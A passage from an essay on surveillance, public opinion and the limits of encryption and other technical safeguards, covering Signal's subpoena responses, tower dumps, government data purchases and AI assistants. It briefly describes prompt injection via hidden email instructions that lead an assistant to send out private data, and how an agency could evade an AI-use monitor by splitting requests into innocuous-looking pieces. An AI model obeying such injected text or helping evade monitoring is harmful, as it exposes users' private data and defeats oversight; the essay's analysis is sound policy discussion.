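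The delay suggests that people did not simply panic. In a blog post about the study, Epifanio and colleagues suggested that the media may have persuaded them. Fear can fade sooner than the opinions it produces. Bove, in *Are the Effects of Terrorism Short-Lived?*, estimates that the emotional effects of deadly attacks in Britain last up to about 120 days. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after September 11, well within that period.

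During the Covid pandemic, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023). To separate the effect of fear from people's existing views, they used weekly changes in local death rates, which frightened people regardless of their politics. A one-standard-deviation rise in worry about health made people 12.9 percentage points more willing to weaken privacy protections.

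They also ran an experiment in which a random half of respondents saw material on overwhelmed hospitals and how fast the virus spreads. Respondents who had not seen it would, on average, support a policy of tracking everybody only if it saved at least 55 lives. Greater fear lowered that figure by about 14 lives. It also made people 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app, which suggests they meant their answers. In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to give up rights, as were Black Americans. Groups that have more often been harmed by official power may value limits on it more, which fits the research on who people imagine as targets.

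Not every test finds an effect of fear. In the German experiment, everyone had to imagine a terrorist attack, and telling people that it endangered them personally did not change their overall support for surveillance. But imagining the attack may have frightened even the comparison group. *Security vs. civil liberties* acknowledges that telling people how many had died in recent attacks did raise support in an earlier experiment.

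Fear of terrorism explains public opinion better than it explains which laws passed. Americans were more worried about terrorism in 2015, when Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, than in 2013, when the House rejected Amash's amendment. Congress also failed to add limits in the calmer years before September 11. If fear were the main obstacle, limits should have been easier to pass when fear was low.

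### Whether any of this shows cause

There is good evidence that fear, question wording, dislike of a party and the choice of target each change what people say about surveillance. Researchers either assigned these factors at random or used events outside respondents' control. The evidence on exit, resignation and low salience is mostly correlations, interviews and the historical record.

None of these studies shows that technical wins reduced support for legal limits. The case for that rests on timing, which is ambiguous. Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in September 2014. By January 2015, Americans had gone back to worrying more about protection from terrorism than about civil liberties, after a brief reversal in 2013. Those dates are consistent with encryption having made people complacent. But Islamic State had also seized much of Iraq and Syria in the same period, and the London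 studies give an independent reason to think that fear of terrorism moves opinion toward security over civil liberties.

The claim that technical wins had no effect is equally unproven. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a sample that WhatsApp cannot read their messages, then ask everyone whether agencies should need a warrant to search Americans' communications, and invite them to sign a petition. With about 3,100 people, they would have a good chance of detecting a drop in support from 50% to 45%.

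Such an experiment would still not detect one possible effect of technical wins. Once companies were free to sell encryption, many had less reason to fight alongside privacy groups, and losing those allies could have weakened the campaign for legal limits without changing voters' opinions.

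## Whether technical safeguards alone can protect civil liberties

Weak public pressure for legal limits would matter much less if encryption and similar tools could protect people without such limits. Some opponents of the Clipper chip thought they could. They reasoned that strong tools make it expensive to collect information about everybody and that governments abandon collection when it costs too much, so a country with good tools doesn't need laws against mass surveillance. This argument assumes that the tools cover the information that matters and keep working even when a government or company doesn't want them to.

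The cypherpunks came closest to believing that technical safeguards alone can protect civil liberties. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) describes their core belief that cryptography can protect individuals from the powerful. This belief rests on the mathematical fact that encrypting a message is far easier than decrypting it without the key, so one person with a laptop can resist a state. Rogaway, a cryptographer, used to think the cypherpunks promised too much. He changed his mind because the leading ones knew more than he did about malware, bugs and the other ways encryption fails in practice, and still thought cryptography could change society.

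In *Wired* in 1994, Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, mocked the idea that technical safeguards alone could protect civil liberties as coming from "people who couldn't go to Woodstock because they had too much trig homework", in a passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005). More seriously, he complained that these people refused to trust escrow agents, judges or officials, and wanted to make wiretapping impossible so that they would be safe whoever won elections.

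That wish looks more reasonable now than it did in 1994, since in 2001 the NSA began wiretapping without the court orders that Baker's readers were supposed to rely on. But Baker had found a gap in the argument, because making wiretaps impossible would make people safe only if wiretaps were the main threat to them.

### What Signal could hand over

The best evidence for relying on technical safeguards comes from Signal's published response to a federal grand jury subpoena from Washington that covered 37 phone numbers (Signal, 2026). Seven of the numbers had no account. For 24 others, Signal had no information from the period in question. For the remaining six, it handed over the times when the accounts were created or last connected, which was all it had.

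The subpoena had asked for nothing else. An earlier request, which Signal also published, had sought names, addresses, correspondence, contacts, groups and call records. Signal thinks investigators are learning how little it keeps. The cypherpunks' reasoning worked in this case. The tool left Signal unable to hand over messages, and prosecutors stopped asking it for them.

Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight requests since 2016, the latest published on 3 November 2026, and there may be others that Signal cannot mention. A subpoena for 37 numbers came with an order to keep it secret for a year, and Signal could publish it only after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) got the order changed. Encryption protected the messages, but the public learned of the request only because of legal action.

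Signal's answer also showed prosecutors that 30 of the 37 people probably had accounts. Having an account reveals little about a person when millions of people use the app. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at New York University and Cornell, points out that it would reveal much more if most users belonged to one political community. An encrypted app therefore protects activists better when many other people use it too.

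Other services keep more data on their users. In 2026 federal prosecutors, also in Washington, tried to make Reddit identify a user who had criticised ICE, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*. They turned to a grand jury four days after an earlier attempt failed in court. The user's anonymity depended on judges and on Reddit's willingness to fight.

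### Messages and the records around them

Most people produce far more data than a Signal account does. Suppose Julia sends César an encrypted message. If the encryption works as designed, the company carrying the message can't learn even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. According to Knodel and colleagues, this protection requires that the app's code be correct, the phone be free of malware, and the users take care of their keys. César can still show the message to anyone, and so can an officer who has unlocked his phone.

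The company may still have metadata showing that Julia wrote to César at 7.15. Signal deals with this mainly by not keeping such records. A "mix network", which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1981, offers stronger protection. Julia's phone wraps the message in several layers of encryption, one for each computer on its route. Each computer removes one layer, waits until it has collected a batch of messages, shuffles them and sends them on. Someone watching the network can't match the messages going in with those coming out, even if they control some of the computers.

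If 100 people send one message each in the same batch, a watcher has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing which is Julia's. But her habits can reveal whom she writes to. Suppose the network has a million equally active users, and Julia writes to César every morning. The watcher compares the recipients of two batches that included her morning message. There is only about a 1% chance (99 × 99 ÷ 1,000,000) that anyone else received a message in both, so César would almost certainly be the only name on both lists. Fake messages can hide the pattern, but they use data and battery. Batching also delays messages, which people dislike in a chat app.

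No such design can hide Julia's phone from her phone company, which must know what tower she is near to put calls through. Police can ask for a "tower dump", a list of every phone that used a particular tower. Cryptography couldn't protect people from these searches, but judges in Mississippi did. A magistrate judge there rejected four FBI applications for tower dumps in early 2025, and in August 2026 a more senior judge agreed that such warrants cannot be specific enough for the Fourth Amendment, according to *3rd party doctrine*, a collection of stories from the technology news site Techdirt.

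### Data that companies can read or sell

At work Julia emails her doctor, searches the web and edits a shared document. The companies running these services can usually read all of it. Some could use encryption to prevent this, as Apple does for people who turn on Advanced Data Protection, but most choose not to.

*What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (Narayanan, 2013) describes two obstacles to protecting privacy with cryptography. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had led a project that let two friends find out when they were near each other without revealing their locations to anyone else, including the company providing the service. Such systems can work, but companies struggle to explain them. Customers may trust an app less if they hear that it can find their friends without knowing where anybody is, because that sounds impossible. Programmers also make mistakes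 with complicated cryptography. A 2009 study found that 11 popular web services had the same basic flaw, which cryptography courses routinely cover.

He thought money was probably the toughest barrier. Companies earn money by reusing personal data, which privacy tools are meant to prevent. He rejected the explanation that people don't want privacy, and concluded that only regulation was strong enough to change companies' incentives. If that is right, Julia needs a law to get the tools in the first place.

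WhatsApp is a partial counterexample. Narayanan had predicted that encryption would suit consumers only if they didn't have to manage keys, and WhatsApp's default encryption met that condition three years later. But WhatsApp did not depend on reading messages, and nothing comparable has happened at search engines and advertising companies, which depend on the data they collect.

Julia's weather app needs her location to give a forecast, and it may sell that location to a data broker. She can deny the app access to her location, but she has to do that for every app. The best-known safeguard for collections of data is differential privacy, which adds a small random error to published results. If 120 customers visited a clinic, the owner of the data might publish 118 or 123, so someone who already knew about 119 of them couldn't be confident that Julia was the other one.

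Rogaway objects that this method treats the data's owner as "the good guy" and the people asking questions as the threat. The owner still has Julia's exact record. The method also wouldn't suit investigators who buy from a broker, because they want to know where a particular phone went and it would tell them only roughly how many phones went there.

The FBI is one of those customers. On 18 March 2026 its director, Kash Patel, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys commercially available information. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this includes location data collected through online advertising, and that Patel's testimony contradicts what his predecessor told Congress in 2023. Senator Wyden asked Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and that its purchases were lawful.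 Senator Cotton defended the practice, arguing that anyone can buy the data.

These purchases are evidence against the idea that governments give up when collection becomes difficult. *Carpenter* made it harder to get location records from phone companies, and Google made it impossible to get them from its servers, but similar information was still for sale. The FBI may also have had other reasons for buying it. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) presents the purchases as a way around *Carpenter*, which would mean that investigators avoid legal limits much as they avoid encryption.

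A law could restrict government purchases of personal data more easily than a technical tool could. *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, reports that Wyden and Senator Mike Lee have introduced a bill requiring federal agencies to get a warrant before buying personal information. Regulators have also had some success against sellers. Techdirt's *location data* page reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court sided eight to one with the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

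Outsiders can't yet tell how much commercial data federal agencies buy. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on intelligence agencies' purchases. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, complains that law enforcement agencies have not done the same. Policies against buying data are also easy to drop. The NSA had a policy against buying Americans' location data, but General Joshua Rudd, the nominee for NSA director, wouldn't commit to keeping it, according to Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*.

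### Cameras and anonymous posts

Julia drives home past a plate reader. She has no technical defence against it, but the camera's owner could install one. The camera itself could compare each plate with a list of wanted cars and send the police only the matches. New Hampshire comes close to this by law, requiring police to delete records of plates that don't match within three minutes. Without such a rule, the owner has a strong reason to keep the records, because old ones sometimes help to solve crimes.

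A woman complains about her employer on a forum, under a false name. Over the past year she has also mentioned her town, her job, her car and her daughter's school year. If each detail fits one American adult in 100, and the details are unrelated, all four fit about 2.7 of the country's 270 million adults. A determined person could always have identified one poster this way. Barak (2026), in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, cites research in which AI models identified anonymous writers on a large scale.

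Encryption cannot protect Julia's posts, because she chose to publish them all. Nor can it stop an AI system from drawing conclusions from her purchases, her license plate records and the numbers she called. Encryption keeps some facts out of the system, but the system can often infer them from the data it has, and attempting this has become inexpensive.

### When an assistant reads the messages

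AI also creates a new weakness in encrypted messaging, where the tools were strongest. For example, Julia might ask her phone's assistant to summarise a group chat. The assistant needs the text her phone has decrypted. If the phone sends that text to a company's server, the company can read the messages, even though encryption protected them on the way to her phone.

Whether Julia keeps her protection depends on where the AI runs. Knodel and colleagues compare several designs.

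| Where the AI processes the messages | As private as end-to-end encryption? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Yes | Phones can run only fairly small models |
| On a server, while they stay encrypted | Yes, in principle | Far too slow and expensive |
| On a server, inside sealed hardware | No, but much better than an ordinary server | Users must trust the hardware and its maker |
| On an ordinary server | No | The company can read the messages |

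César's tiny RSA key, made from the primes 2 and 11, lets a server multiply numbers it sees only in encrypted form. The number 3 encrypts to 5, and 5 encrypts to 15. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers to get 75, divides by 22 and returns the remainder, 9. César decrypts 9 with his private key and gets 15, which is 3 × 5. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation, including those inside an AI model. The paper cites an estimate of about $5,000 a word for an average-sized language model, so a 50-word summary would cost $250,000. The estimate dates from around the start of 2025 and the cost may have fallen since, but it would have to fall enormously to be practical.

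Sealed hardware is the practical compromise. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, encrypts a request on its way to a special server, processes it there in readable form and then deletes it. The hardware is meant to stop even Apple from reading the request. The cryptographer Matthew Green considers this a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" because it depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right (Green (2025), in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*). Researchers have repeatedly broken other companies' sealed hardware. Green still thinks Apple's approach is much better than sending data to ordinary servers.

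Julia doesn't control the choice alone, because César could turn on an assistant that uploads every message he receives, including hers. Knodel and colleagues recommend that such assistants be off by default, and that companies stop advertising end-to-end encryption without qualification if outsiders routinely process the messages. Companies can ignore these recommendations unless a court or regulator decides that their advertising misled people.

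The next generation of assistants will act as well as read. In June 2026 Apple announced a more capable Siri that would use Google's Gemini models. *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), also by Green, gives the example of asking such an assistant to arrange a business dinner for six. The assistant might read years of messages to learn that one guest has an allergy, and find out about his affair in the process. To find a restaurant, it has to send some of this information to a search engine. Sealed hardware can't prevent that, because sending information out is part of the task. A stranger could also hide instructions in an email that trick the assistant into sending out private data.

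A reader replied that Apple's assistant reportedly has no direct access to the public internet, which would prevent some of these leaks. But this restriction would also make the assistant less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax it.

Green's larger worry is that governments will want to question the assistant directly. Police could ask it whether Julia seems to be cheating on her taxes, and tell themselves that they were respecting her privacy because no officer had read her messages. Even if the AI ran on her phone, her privacy would depend only on who was allowed to talk to it. Green concludes that any protection from this "lives in law and politics and corporate incentives", although in 2025 he had advised readers not to expect the law to protect them.

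### Safeguards inside AI models

AI companies can also try to stop their models from carrying out surveillance. They write usage rules into contracts, train models to refuse certain requests, and monitor use, often with another AI that flags suspicious patterns.

After OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon, Barak, a computer scientist at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that the true test would be the company's safeguards and its ability to monitor use, not the wording of the contract. He argues that a safeguard against mass surveillance doesn't have to be perfect, because such surveillance operates on so large a scale.

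A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each improper request has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being noticed by a monitor. An official who looks up a former partner once will almost certainly get away with it, but an agency that makes 10,000 improper requests has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping notice. Monitoring would therefore be poor at catching the kind of abuse that turned towns against plate readers, but good at catching a programme aimed at the whole country.

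The calculation fails if the agency finds a form of request that the monitor always misses. For example, it could request summaries one file at a time, so that each request looks like ordinary office work. In a similar example from Barak, a tax agency's leaders order AI workers to audit their political enemies. Each AI might have no way of knowing why its superiors picked that person, even though a human inspector who reads the news might notice.

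Somebody also has to act on what the monitor finds. OpenAI's contract lets it install its own safeguards and send engineers to work alongside the Pentagon. That should make monitoring easier than it was for Anthropic, which couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. But the deal's protection against domestic mass surveillance covers only the Pentagon, not the FBI or ICE, and Barak acknowledges that it doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. The NSA was outside the deal when he wrote, and OpenAI had promised to announce any change publicly.

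All of these safeguards last only as long as the people who control the model want them. A company can rewrite its rules after losing a contract, or retrain a model to refuse less. A customer can buy from someone else, or run a model that anyone can download and modify. Encryption is different, because Signal could not read Julia's old messages even if its managers changed their minds. A model that refuses to spy on her can still read everything it has been given, so her protection depends mostly on the model continuing to refuse.

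Barak wants to "implement and regulate" technical safeguards, not substitute them for law. He hopes companies will measure the risk of AI-enabled surveillance as carefully as that of AI-assisted bioweapons. His point that enforcement matters more than wording applies to statutes as much as to contracts.

### Laws that fail in secret

*What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (Narayanan, 2013) argues that the cypherpunks beat the government over encryption, but that their victory did "miserably little to save privacy". Whittaker's history of the period later reached a similar judgement. Encryption spread where everyone involved wanted it, as with card payments. Narayanan thought it did not overturn governments because most citizens of democracies didn't want to overturn them.

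The essays came out in the spring of 2013, just before Snowden's disclosures. The secret phone-records programme he revealed showed how badly legal limits can fail, which considerably strengthened the cypherpunks' case.

Rogaway drew the opposite lesson from Narayanan's. He thought cryptographers had failed by not building enough tools against mass surveillance, and urged them to build more. But he didn't think cryptography automatically helps the weak. Film companies use it to control what customers do with films they have paid for. Identity-based encryption lets people use an email address as a public key, but a central authority issues all the private keys and could read everybody's messages, as the government could have done with Clipper.

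The strongest argument for technical safeguards is that officials can break a law in secret or persuade Congress to repeal it, while encryption keeps working. Encryption doesn't depend on honest judges, and it protects foreigners, whom American surveillance law mostly leaves out. It also protects past messages. If Congress repealed a warrant requirement tomorrow, the government could demand years of records that companies had stored while the requirement was in force, but not messages that Signal never had.

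However, governments can use the law against privacy tools. Britain's secret notice led Apple to withdraw Advanced Data Protection from British customers, and the mathematics of encryption could not prevent it. Narayanan pointed out that phones and apps now update themselves, so people have to trust the company that writes the software. A company that wanted or was ordered to weaken the encryption on Julia's next message could send her a new version of the software.

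Still, such a change is harder to hide than a secret legal opinion. Apple's British customers could see that the feature was gone, and outside experts would probably spot an app that secretly copied every message. But this advantage of tools over law applies only to information that the tools cover. Julia's phone company still knows which towers she passed, and the plate reader still photographed her car.

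The most durable law for those records would require companies and police to delete them quickly or never collect them. A later government could repeal it and start collecting again, but it couldn't recover the earlier records.
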